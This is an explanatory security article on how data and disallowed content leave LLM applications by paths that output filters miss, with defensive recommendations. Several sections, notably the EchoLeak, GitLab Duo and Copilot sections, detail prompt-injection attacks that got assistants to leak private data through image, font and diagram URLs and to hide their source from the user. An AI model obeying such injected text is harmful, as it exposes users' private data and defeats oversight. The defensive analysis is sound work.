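# Output paths that bypass output filtering in LLM applications

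## How LLM applications send out information and where filters sit

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and generates a continuation. Companies use these models to build applications such as customer service chatbots, coding assistants, and tools that answer questions from a firm's own documents. Developers usually add an output filter, which blocks, removes or rewrites model output before the application passes it on. They usually apply it to the text that the user will see.

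An output path is any route by which something the model produced leaves the application's control, whether or not a person sees it. A filter on one path has no effect on output that takes another. Text shown on a screen is one such path, but there are others. If an answer contains an image, the user's browser may request that image from whatever address the model wrote. If the model calls for a web search, the search terms go to the company that runs the search engine. The application may copy both into its logs. A sink is the place where the output takes effect, such as a browser, a tool, a log store or a network connection.

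### One request, from question to log

Guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes a business that lets its staff query its own documents. In this example, a staff member asks about the refund process for a particular customer.

The application first assembles the model's input by joining the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, the new question and descriptions of any tools the model may use. It then searches the document store and adds the passages it finds. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. In some applications the model also writes the search query, so some output leaves the model before it has written an answer.

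The model may next generate a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is structured output that makes the application run a function, such as one that looks up an order or sends an email. The application runs the function with the model's arguments, appends the result to the sequence and calls the model again. This loop can repeat many times before the model writes anything for the user. Along the way, some models also generate reasoning text, which the application may show, hide or store.

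The application sends the final answer to the output filter and then to the user's browser or app. The browser renders the answer, turning text marked up in HTML or the simpler Markdown into a display, and it can fetch images and other resources as it does so. Meanwhile, the application records the exchange in its logs and may save a file or a note for later conversations.

| Point in the request | What leaves | Sink | Does a filter on the displayed answer read it? |
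|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | A query the model wrote | Document store or outside search service | No |
| Tool call | Function name and arguments | Database, mail server, web address | No |
| Reasoning text | Intermediate text | Screen or log | Only if the developer includes it |
| Displayed answer | The answer | User's screen | Yes |
| Rendering | Requests for images and other resources | Outside web hosts | It reads the address as text, but not the request |
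| Saved files and memory | Documents and notes | Later sessions, other users, other programs | No |
| Logging | Copies of inputs, answers and tool calls | Log store, sometimes an outside monitoring company | At most the answer |
| Observable behaviour | Timing and length of responses | Anyone who can watch the traffic | No |

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, now takes a similarly wide view in its Top 10 ranking of the main risks of LLM applications, the 2026 edition of which appeared in August. According to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells testing and monitoring for such applications, OWASP's entry on sensitive information disclosure covers data that gets out through tool-call arguments, reasoning traces, retrieved passages, logs, telemetry, and response timing and length. OWASP asks developers to apply the same redaction rules to each of these as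 to the response, according to the summary.

### What an output filter reads

Three quite different techniques go by the name of output filter.

A trained classifier is a model, often smaller than the one that writes the answers, that has learned from labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. It reads the answer, sometimes together with the question, and returns a score for categories such as violence or self-harm. The application blocks anything above a threshold, and a stricter threshold catches more bad answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Because a classifier responds to meaning, it can catch a dangerous instruction even in unforeseen wording, but a long web address or a run of digits gives it much less meaning to assess.

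Pattern matching detects secrets by their characters. A developer specifies the format of each kind of secret, such as the fixed prefix that begins many access keys or the checksum that payment card numbers satisfy. The method takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. It finds only secrets that appear in a format someone has described, so it misses a medical history, which has no particular format, and a key spelled backwards, which no longer matches its format.

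A markup sanitizer parses the answer as HTML or Markdown, keeps permitted elements such as headings and lists, and removes others, such as scripts. Some sanitizers also check the host name in each link or image address. Sanitizers don't check what the text means, so they don't remove a paragraph of salary details in plain text.

Suppose the refund answer contains a polite explanation and an image whose URL includes the customer's name. A classifier will probably not flag the answer, and a pattern matcher will not find a key in it. Of the three filters, only a sanitizer that checks hosts has a good chance of removing the image.

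### Leaks, disallowed content and executed output

Developers use these filters against failures that have little in common beyond the output path.

Egress is data leaving the application or its network for an outside party, and exfiltration is egress of private data to someone not entitled to it. Whether sending a piece of text counts as exfiltration therefore depends on who receives it. For example, a customer's refund record can properly appear on a staff member's screen, but the same record in the access log of a stranger's web server is a breach. A check against exfiltration has to examine the destination as well as the content.

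Disallowed content, such as instructions for making a weapon, can reach a user. The text itself is the problem, regardless of who receives it or whether it appears in the chat window, a downloadable file, or an argument to another program.

Output can also do harm when another program executes it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines this weakness as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling of the outputs generated by large language models" before they pass to other components and systems. Its examples include model output that an application runs as a command in a system shell, model-written script that a browser runs (cross-site scripting, or XSS), and database queries, file paths and email templates built from unsanitized model text. Because a user's prompt can steer what the model writes, OWASP compares the weakness to giving users indirect access to extra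 functions.

Whether text is dangerous in this sense depends on the program that receives it. The apostrophe in a surname like O'Hara is harmless on a web page, but in a carelessly assembled database query it can end a string early and turn what follows into a command. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to encode its output for each place it is used. For databases it recommends parameterized queries, which send the command and the values separately so that values are never run as commands. A classifier in front of the chat window neither encodes output nor separates values from commands.

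The 2026 edition moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth, but Respan notes that the entry now also covers insecure code written by assistants. *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", describes nearly the same fault in MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses.

The categories overlap in practice. In one of OWASP's scenarios for improper output handling, a web-page summarizer reads hidden instructions on a page, encodes private material from the user's conversation and sends it to an attacker's server.

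### Prompt injection and the conditions for data theft

The hidden instructions in that scenario are a prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads and then follows as if it were an instruction from its user or developer. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, the database fault in the O'Hara example.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the cause to how the application assembles the model's input. The application joins instructions, question and documents into a single sequence, and models cannot reliably distinguish which parts carry authority. If a document in the refund archive tells the assistant to collect other customers' records and email them to some address, the model may well comply, though it may not do so on every run. A warning in the system prompt makes compliance less likely but doesn't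 rule it out. According to Respan, the 2026 OWASP entry acknowledges that language models have no clean equivalent of the parameterized queries that keep commands and values apart in databases.

Willison argues that data theft becomes possible when one system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. An email assistant can have all three. The mailbox holds private messages, anyone can add text to it by sending an email, and the assistant can send replies. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, because there is nothing to steal, the attacker cannot give the assistant instructions, or the data cannot reach the attacker. Willison counts any web request as outward communication, including one that loads an image, as well as a link that the user might click.

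He lists seventeen published attacks, from one on ChatGPT in April 2023 to one on Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2025. He reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by locking down the route by which the data left. The models could still read and follow injected instructions afterwards, but attackers could no longer use that route to get the stolen data out. This is a good reason to work on output paths, though each fix covered a route that somebody had already found.

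The other approach is to detect the attack. Willison distrusts commercial "guardrail" products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. If every attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a real attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, similarly asks developers in the OWASP (2026) announcement to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

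It is less clear how often such attacks happen outside research. For its 2026 ranking, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. It gave this incident data a quarter of the weight and a vote of practitioners three quarters. Prompt injection ranked first overall, but according to Respan it would fall out of the top ten on incident counts alone. The project's leaders attribute the gap to good defences. The counts are equally consistent with successful attacks being rarer than practitioners believe, or with victims seldom noticing or reporting them.

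Output can also leak sensitive information without an attacker. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre points out that staff paste configuration text and code into an LLM for help, and that any passwords or access keys they include may reappear in the model's output or be exposed through logging and sharing. In its refund example, an assistant with weak access controls may reveal sensitive customer details or internal notes when it answers a question about process. A defence that checks only for malicious instructions would miss both kinds of leak.

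### Confinement and complete mediation

Lampson (1973) described a version of this problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program, which Lampson called a service, on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot transmit the data to anyone except its caller. Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a faulty computation, whose wrong results are evidence of the fault.

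Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. It could remember the data until its owner next called it, write a file, send a message to another program, or encode information in the bill. Less obviously, it could open and close files in a pattern that another program detects through the file locks, or vary its load on the machine so that a program running alongside could measure the slowdown. Lampson sorted these into storage channels, legitimate channels (the bill), and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. He wrote that the operating system has to enumerate all the channels and block each one, but conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way of identifying every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

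Lampson's three kinds of channel have close parallels in an LLM application. Logs, files and saved memory are storage channels, answers and tool calls are legitimate channels, and timing is a covert channel. Lampson worried about a service that worked for a dishonest owner, whereas a model that leaks may simply have read the wrong document, but his rules still apply. Transitivity requires any untrusted program called by a confined program to be confined too, which applies directly to a model's tools. Masking requires the caller to determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. An application partly follows this rule when it takes an email's recipient from its own records and lets the model write only the wording.

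Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored data in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of these, complete mediation, requires a check of authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Applied to model output, the principle requires a check on every transfer, whether it carries the finished answer, an error report or a debugging log.

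The principle of fail-safe defaults bases decisions on what is permitted instead of what is excluded. If a developer forgets to permit something legitimate, users complain and the developer finds the mistake, but normal use may never reveal a failure to forbid something harmful. An allowlist applies this principle by listing the permitted destinations or elements, with everything else refused.

A web page's content security policy (CSP) can include an allowlist of hosts from which the page may load resources. The browser enforces the policy even when a filter has missed something in the answer. OWASP recommends a strict CSP to protect against scripts in model output. A CSP does not apply to server-side fetches, in which the provider's own server requests an address it was given.

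### How much a restricted path can carry

An allowlist restricts an output path but doesn't necessarily close it. If the model can choose among several permitted actions and an outsider can see its choice, the choice itself carries information.

One choice among *N* distinguishable events can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, because a message of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values and the observer needs a different event for each. A choice among eight permitted links can therefore carry 3 bits. A six-digit passcode has a million possible values, or just under 20 bits, so seven successive choices among the eight links are enough to convey it. A single web address in which the model can freely write 40 characters from an alphabet of 64 can carry 240 bits.

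The count has to include everything the observer can distinguish, including the order and timing of requests, and inaction if the observer can notice it. Noise and unequal probabilities reduce the capacity below the limit. Lampson applied the same reasoning to the bill, where suitably restricting the format cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. He also suggested bounding the capacity of covert channels as a cheaper alternative for customers who could accept some leakage.

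## Links, images and markup in the displayed answer

An image in a chatbot's answer starts out as text. In Markdown, the model writes an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and a web address in round brackets. The application's rendering code turns this into an HTML image element with the same address. To load the picture, the browser looks up the host named in the address, connects to it and requests the rest of the address. If the server returns an error instead of a picture, the user sees a broken-image symbol. All this happens without a click or a permission prompt.

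Private data gets out through the requested address, which whoever runs the server can read in its access log. The part of an address after the host name has no fixed meaning, and the browser has to request the address to find out whether a file exists there. The model can therefore put anything in that part that the syntax of addresses allows, such as a customer's name or a whole paragraph encoded as letters and digits. The data arrives with the request, even if the server has no picture to send back.

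In December 2025, veganmosfet demonstrated the whole sequence on Dify, an open-source platform for building LLM applications, in *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend*. The test chatbot answered questions from two PDF files. One contained hidden text telling the model to include an image with the user's name in its address whenever someone asked about prompt engineering. When a user did, the application retrieved that passage, the model wrote the image reference, and the browser sent the name to the researcher's server. Dify's front end loaded images from any host, and by default no CSP restricted them. The write-up does not mention a fix.

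MITRE lists the technique as AML.T0077, *LLM Response Rendering*, in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry defines it as getting a model to respond with private information that is hidden from the user once the client renders the response. The user sees an image, which may be tiny, but not its address, so even someone who reads the whole answer may not notice the leak.

Roman Samoilenko described this path in ChatGPT in April 2023, using a single-pixel image. Willison, in *12 items tagged “markdown-exfiltration”*, collected similar reports over the next fourteen months about Google Bard, Writer, Amazon Q, NotebookLM and GitHub Copilot Chat, and noted a fix for each. Amazon stopped its assistant from displaying links, while GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains. OpenAI began checking each image address before displaying it in December 2023, but at first left its iOS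 app unprotected.

### Clicks, automatic loading and previews

An ordinary link can carry data in its address just as an image can, but the browser sends nothing until the user clicks. A link preview is the small card, usually with a title and a thumbnail, that a messaging app adds to a message containing a link. To make the card, the app fetches the linked page as soon as the message arrives, so the data in the link's address is sent without a click.

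| | Link | Image | Link preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the request | The user clicks | The browser renders the answer | The messaging app receives the message |
| What sends it | The user's browser | The user's browser | Usually the messaging company's server |
| What the user sees | A label, which need not resemble the address | A picture or a broken-image symbol | A preview card, or a bare link if the fetch fails |
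| Does the chat page's CSP restrict it? | No | Yes, if the policy covers images | No |

Links are the least reliable of these for an attacker because many users will ignore them. But they are also hard to restrict, since a CSP governs which resources a page loads and doesn't govern where a user goes by clicking. An application that blocks every external image may therefore still leak data through a link.

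When a browser requests an image, it reveals information about the user even if the image address contains no private data. In May 2026, Permiso's *ChatGPhish* described an attack in which a user asked ChatGPT to summarize a web page where an attacker had added instructions. ChatGPT's answer included the attacker's images and links. The image requests revealed the user's IP address, browser details and when the answer appeared. They contained nothing from the conversation, because the attacker had written the addresses in advance.

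More seriously, Permiso, a security company, got ChatGPT to display a false account warning with a clickable link or, in another version, a QR code for the user to scan with a phone. A text filter can read the image's address but not the QR code in it, and the owner of the server hosting the image can replace it after the filter has passed it. OpenAI's disclosure programme eventually marked the report as a duplicate of an earlier one, and Permiso did not report a fix.

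### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot already had protections against these paths when Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, examined it. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only employees can query it, but anyone can send an employee an email, which adds text to the material Copilot searches.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of an attack that needed a single email. The email contained instructions to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. When an employee later asked Copilot a question and the search returned the email, Copilot followed the instructions.

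The researchers called the attack zero-click because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack still depended on the employee asking a question that brought the email into the search results. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on everyday subjects such as onboarding and leave. Search systems of this kind commonly split long documents into pieces, and each piece can match different questions.

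The attack had to get past four safeguards. The first was a classifier for what Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), meant to stop malicious instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Colleagues often email each other instructions, so there was little to distinguish the attack from ordinary email. Ravia adds that good datasets of real injections for training such a classifier are scarce.

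Copilot's answers next passed through a filter that removed links to outside sites. It recognised Markdown's inline links, in which the address directly follows the label, but missed reference links, in which the label is in the sentence and the address is on its own line further down. The chat window made these links clickable, which gave the researchers an attack that needed one click. The filter also missed reference-style images, which allowed an attack without a click.

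The browser still blocked the image because Copilot's CSP permitted images only from certain hosts, which did not include the attacker's. The researchers therefore looked for a permitted host that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and another in Teams, which had no such condition. The browser contacted Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server. The Cloud Security Alliance describes another Copilot attack, SearchLeak, that used a Bing address in the same way.

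The remaining safeguard was that Copilot named the sources of its answers, which could have led a suspicious user to the email. In the email, the attacker asked the reader never to refer to it, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out. This safeguard could not have stopped the data from leaving, and it relied on the same model that was following the attacker's instructions.

Unsurprisingly, persuasive wording got past the classifier and the source references, since both depended on how a model interpreted text. The link filter and the CSP were fixed rules in ordinary software. They failed because their developers had overlooked some cases, and developers can address those gaps.

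Aim found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public accounts, say Microsoft completed the repair in May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on June 11, 2025, as CVE-2025-32711. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for such a repair, and said it took that long partly because the problem was new.

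heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said nobody had exploited it. Aim knew of no affected customers either. Neither Goldman nor Ravia explains how Microsoft reached its conclusion, but the company was in a good position to check because the final version of the attack would have sent the stolen data through its own Teams service.

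### Filters that read less than the display does

The link filter matched only one way of writing a link, but the chat window rendered several. Ravia lists three variants of the reference form that Copilot failed to remove. Many renderers also accept links and images written in HTML, and turn bare URLs into links.

A developer could write a search pattern for each of these, but the patterns would have to cover everything the renderer accepts, including malformed markup, because an attacker needs only one form that the developer missed. Someone would also have to revise the patterns whenever the rendering library changed.

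Parsing avoids most of this work. A parser converts the answer into a tree of elements such as paragraphs, lists, links and images. All the ways of writing an image produce the same kind of element, with an address attached, so the filter needs one rule for images instead of one for each spelling. It can work as follows:

1. Parse the complete answer with the same library, version and settings as the display uses.
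2. Go through the tree and keep only the types of element on an allowlist.
3. Check the address of each remaining link or image against a list of permitted hosts.
4. Write a new answer from what is left of the tree, and pass that to the display.

If an application checks the parsed tree but then forwards the original text, the display parses that text again, and any difference between the two parsers could let markup bypass the filter. The filter is therefore best placed after the last conversion, where it can check the HTML elements that the browser is about to show.

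The allowlist also removes markup that the developer has never heard of, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires. A search for forbidden patterns would let such markup through.

An allowlist still has to suit the harm the developer wants to prevent. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes a filter that parsed its input and kept only permitted elements, but did not stop source code from leaking. GitLab Duo is an assistant on the software development platform GitLab, and it can read whatever its user can read. The researchers hid instructions in a proposed code change in a public project. When a user asked Duo about the file, Duo fetched code from one of the user's private projects, encoded it and wrote it into the address of an HTML image.

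GitLab passed Duo's answers through DOMPurify, a widely used sanitizer that is mainly designed to stop scripts and keeps images, forms and links by default. DOMPurify therefore worked as designed, and the browser sent the code to the researchers' server. Duo also rendered its answers line by line as they arrived, which contributed to the fault because HTML could become active before the parser had determined whether it belonged to a harmless code sample.

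Legit Security reported the flaw on February 12, 2025. By the time Legit Security published its account on May 22, GitLab had stopped Duo from rendering elements such as images and forms that pointed outside GitLab's domain.

Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion by reasoning, without experiments. They recommend restricting output to a safe subset of Markdown, but they predict in their table of defences that this restriction will fail against automatic image loading, while a strict CSP will succeed. That prediction fits the Duo case. The restriction probably fails because their safe subset includes plain images. An application whose users don't need external images can leave images out of the Markdown it allows.

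The same authors report that Copilot has begun to strip reference-style links and embedded images from incoming external content. This prevents the model from copying a ready-made link out of an email, but the model can still compose a link that the email describes in words, so the answer needs its own check.

### Style sheets, drawings, diagrams and formulas

Browsers load external content through more than image elements. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a feature that appeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot in autumn 2025 and previewed HTML that Copilot had written. The preview removed image elements. Rehberger asked Copilot to write a page that tried to load external content in as many ways as possible, and one method worked, a background image specified in the style sheet that controlled the page's appearance.

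Copilot's CSP restricted the sources of background images but was looser about fonts. Rehberger prepared a Word document with hidden instructions that made Copilot search for a particular email, put its contents in a font URL and open the preview. The user in the demonstration typed only "hi there". Rehberger reported the flaw on October 16, 2025, four months after EchoLeak was disclosed, and Microsoft completed the fix (CVE-2026-24299) on March 5, 2026.

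Embrace The Red also found that the CSP differed between the Microsoft products in which Copilot appeared. A CSP belongs to the web page, so a chat component embedded in several pages is subject to each page's own policy. The component's supplier cannot rely on customers' pages to block outside requests unless it tells customers that their pages must do so.

SVG is an image format in which text describes lines and shapes. When a web page loads an SVG file as an ordinary image, browsers disable scripts in it and do not load outside resources. If the model writes the SVG straight into the HTML of its answer, those restrictions do not apply. The drawing becomes part of the page and can contain scripts, links, style rules and references to outside images. The application can convert the drawing to a bitmap on a machine without network access. Otherwise, its sanitizer needs a separate allowlist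 for SVG elements.

Answers can also contain diagrams written in Mermaid, a simple notation that a program turns into flow charts and similar figures. Models usually write Mermaid in a code block, which a Markdown sanitizer treats as plain text, and a separate program draws the diagram afterwards. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* describes how the AI code editor Cursor drew Mermaid diagrams in its chat window that could include images from outside servers. After a successful prompt injection, the address of such an image could carry private data to the outside server.

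Debian's *CVE-2025-54132* records a fix in Cursor version 1.3. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-61589* describes a second flaw, with bypasses that this fix did not cover. According to SentinelOne, Cursor's maker, Anysphere, fixed the second flaw in version 1.7.

Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports a related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in white text in an Excel file. When a user asked for a summary of the file, Copilot collected recent emails and put them in a link inside a Mermaid diagram. The data left only when the user clicked the diagram, whereas Cursor fetched its images automatically. By September 26, 2025, Microsoft had fixed the flaw by removing links from diagrams.

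Spreadsheet formulas can leak secrets even if a filter catches every secret in the model's output. Suppose an application lets the model fill in cells, or write a table that the user opens in a spreadsheet program. The program treats a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. Some functions fetch a picture or data from a web address, and a formula can build that address from the contents of other cells. The model's output then contains a reference to cell B7 but not the salary in it, which the spreadsheet program inserts into the address after the filter has checked the output.

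Some spreadsheet programs warn the user before contacting an outside address. The application can do better by storing the model's output as text, so that the program never runs it as a formula. If users want formulas, the developer can limit them to a list of functions that only calculate, such as sums and averages.

### Link previews in messaging apps

Many developers make an assistant available in Slack, Telegram or Discord as well as on their own web page. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that Slack and Discord "unfurl" links posted in a chat, fetching the address to show a title and picture. If a prompt injection makes the assistant post an address containing private data, the preview request sends the data to the server at that address.

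A filter in the application's own chat window doesn't prevent this. The sanitizer often runs in that window's code, and the browser enforces the CSP for that page, but a message to Slack goes from the application's server to Slack's server without passing through either. Removing markup beforehand doesn't help much, because messaging apps also detect addresses in plain text. The app fetches the page when the message arrives, so a user who notices a strange link can't prevent the request by deleting it.

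*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, tested this with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people often operate through messages. OpenClaw was vulnerable with the default settings for Telegram, and the test site's log shows a preview request that contained a name and an access key. The result depends on both the agent and the messaging app, so PromptArmor lets users test other combinations on the same site.

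OpenClaw's users can turn off link previews by setting `linkPreview` to `false` in the Telegram section of its configuration file. PromptArmor says users must change this setting themselves and does not mention a change to the default. In Slack, the application that posts a message controls whether its links are previewed. Willison relays Rehberger's advice to set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to `false` when sending a message through Slack's API.

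These properties are set on each message, so a developer who sets them for ordinary answers may forget them in a function that posts error reports or daily summaries. Sending everything through one shared function that always sets them is safer. PromptArmor would like messaging companies to offer a preview setting for each chat or channel, so that an administrator could turn off previews wherever an assistant takes part.

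With previews off, the address still appears in the message and a user may click it. The application's server therefore has to check all links, including plain-text addresses, against the list of permitted hosts used for the web page before it posts the message.

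## Response fields left unchecked and checks that come too late

An output filter examines only the fields of a model's response that a developer has connected to it. The response is usually a structured object with several fields. One contains the text meant for the user. If the model calls a tool, other fields contain the tool's name and arguments, and a reasoning model may put its intermediate text in a separate field. Some models also return images or audio.

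Suppose a staff member asks the refund assistant to tell a customer that the money is on its way. The model calls an email tool, puts the customer's full card number in the message body, and writes "I've emailed the customer" as its answer. A pattern matcher could easily detect the card number in the email, but it will miss the number if it scans only the answer.

### Which fields four filtering products check

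Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running models, offers a filter called Guardrails. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, when an application uses tools, the filter evaluates the text of the model's response, but not the arguments of a tool call, the results that the application returns to the model, or the descriptions of the tools. These exclusions apply to every kind of check in Guardrails, including the one for sensitive information.

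Foundry, Microsoft's platform for running models on Azure, has four checkpoints: the user's input, tool calls, tool responses and the final output. The checkpoints for tool calls and tool responses are in preview and available only for agents.

OpenAI's Agents SDK and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails are libraries that developers build into their own applications. OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes checks on final output and tool calls, but developers have to write and attach these checks themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, a response that contains tool calls but no text skips the text output checks. NVIDIA's checks on tool calls run only on an experimental engine that developers have to switch on.

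The vendors don't date these pages, so the last column shows when the text was current.

| Product | Answer text | Tool arguments | Reasoning text | Current in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Yes | No | Not listed | 2026 |
| Foundry guardrails (Microsoft) | Yes | Agents only, in preview | Not listed | June 2026 |
| Agents SDK (OpenAI) | If the developer attaches a check | If the developer attaches a check to a function tool | Not listed | March 2026 |
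| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | If the developer configures a check | Optional check of structure only | If the developer writes a check | October 2026 (tool calls) |

An application can have guardrails and still leave some outputs unchecked. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in an application with several agents, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. Tool guardrails apply to functions that the developer has defined, but not to tools that OpenAI hosts. They also don't apply to the built-in tools that control a computer, run shell commands and edit files, where a mistake could do a lot of damage.

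If a developer misspells the name of a tool check in NeMo's configuration, the library may fall back to its default engine and run none of the tool checks, logging only a warning. Setting `require_iorails=True` makes the application stop with an error instead.

AWS lets developers mark the parts of a message that the guardrail should assess, but its documentation is inconsistent about the rest. AWS states in one passage that the guardrail skips all unmarked text and in another that a word filter still examines it. Developers can test this with the guardrail's trace, an optional diagnostic record that includes how many characters the guardrail assessed. In AWS's example, it assessed 39 of 72 characters.

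The classifiers themselves can check tool arguments. agentgateway, a proxy that passes requests to models, can use the same Bedrock guardrails. By default, it sends the guardrails message text and tool results, but developers can change a setting to send tool arguments too.

### Tool arguments and structured data

Some applications don't run anything when the model calls a tool, but display the tool's arguments to the user as the answer. Developers often do this to get data in a fixed form, such as an order number, a status and a short explanation, by defining a tool that takes those items as arguments. With Bedrock, the guardrail doesn't evaluate the field that contains the explanation, so both disallowed content and private data could reach the user.

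Other applications ask the model to write the data as JSON, a text format for structured data, in the ordinary answer field. A text filter receives this output, but JSON can represent any character as a numeric code, so the text of a name or key may differ before and after decoding. Decoding the JSON first and then checking the values is safer.

A schema specifies which fields the data may contain and what type of value each can hold. NVIDIA's tool-call check blocks calls that name an undeclared tool or have arguments that don't match the schema, but it doesn't examine what the arguments mean. If a weather tool accepts a city as free text, the check would also allow a customer's medical history in that field.

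Developers can limit how much information an unchecked field can carry by tightening its schema. A choice among eight listed cities carries at most 3 bits, whereas 200 free characters from an alphabet of 64 can carry 1,200. NVIDIA doesn't check the arguments of tools hosted by a model provider, because the provider decides what form those calls take.

Schemas contain text, including field names, descriptions and lists of permitted values. The model may copy a permitted value into its output. If users or outside services can supply schemas, the application should treat them as untrusted input. Bedrock's guardrail doesn't evaluate schemas that the developer sends as part of a tool definition.

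AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows how to add the missing checks in Strands, AWS's library for building agents. Before the agent runs a tool, the added code sends the arguments to a guardrail and cancels the call if the guardrail flags them. Other checks cover incoming messages and tool results.

The sample code is a useful start, but it checks only arguments that are plain strings, so it misses text inside a list or a nested object. It also checks each string separately, so it might not recognise a passage split between an email's subject and its body. Joining all the decoded values into one text before the check would fix both problems. The code also applies the guardrail's input rules to tool arguments, so a rule set up only for output has no effect there.

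NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a component that runs output checks after every model call, including calls in which the model requests a tool. How much this helps depends on what the check reads. The sample check in NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* asks a second model to judge the text of the assistant's message, but the prompt leaves out the tool arguments.

The same guide demonstrates a gap on the input side. NVIDIA gave GPT-5 a tool that returned a violent phrase as a customer's ID. With no checks, or with a check on the user's input alone, GPT-5 typically repeated the phrase in its answer. After NVIDIA added an output check, the application refused to respond. NVIDIA presents these as typical results and does not say how many times it ran the test. The output check worked because the phrase ended up in the answer text, and it might not have worked if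 GPT-5 had put the phrase in an argument for another tool.

### Reasoning text, media and diagnostic records

A model may list a customer's address and payment history in its reasoning and then leave both out of the answer. It may also work through a dangerous request in some detail and then refuse it. In both cases the answer passes the filter, but the application may show the reasoning in a panel beside the answer or store it in a log.

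NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content* warns that reasoning can contain sensitive information. NeMo puts the reasoning in a separate variable, and the developer has to write a check for it. NVIDIA's simplest examples search for words such as "confidential", and NVIDIA says they are for learning, not production. Sensitive data such as an address rarely appears with the word "confidential", so a production check would have to look for the data itself.

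An application can avoid this problem by not forwarding the reasoning. Some providers already withhold it. According to AWS's *Reasoning capabilities*, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite returns "REDACTED" in place of the reasoning. AWS has kept the field so that it can return the reasoning text in future. If it does, an application that copies the whole response to the browser could start exposing reasoning without any change to its own code. The server should therefore use an allowlist to copy only the fields it needs.

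Images and audio need a different check, because a text filter can't read words drawn in a picture or spoken in a recording. The application can extract those words with text recognition or transcription and send them to the filter. AWS's *Concepts* describes a newer Bedrock content-checking interface that currently accepts only text. It returns scores without blocking anything, so the application has to act on them.

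A filter's own output can contain the text it removed. When Bedrock's guardrail masks a name, it puts a placeholder in the answer, but the trace contains the original answer and the detected name. Developers may well turn tracing on to tell masked answers from blocked ones, since the reported stop reason is the same for both. AWS warns them to treat the trace as sensitive and keep it out of ordinary logs.

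### Checking an answer while it streams

Models generate text one token at a time, and most chat applications stream it, displaying each piece as it arrives. If the filter waits for the complete answer, the user will already have read part of it. Removing text from the screen afterwards doesn't undo this, and it can't recall a request the browser has sent or words a voice assistant has spoken.

The alternative is to hold some text back. If the application collects *n* tokens before each check, the first text appears after *n/r + c* seconds, where *r* is the number of tokens the model generates per second and *c* is the number of seconds the check takes. Holding back 200 tokens at 50 tokens a second delays the first text by 4 seconds, plus the time for the check. The table shows the options for an 800-token answer at the same speed.

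| Method | First text appears after | Number of checks | Text shown before its check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole answer first | 16 seconds + *c* | 1 | None |
| Check chunks of 200 tokens first | 4 seconds + *c* | 4 | None |
| Check chunks of 50 tokens first | 1 second + *c* | 16 | None |
| Show text at once, check every 200 tokens | Almost no delay | 4 | Up to 200 tokens, plus any generated during the check |

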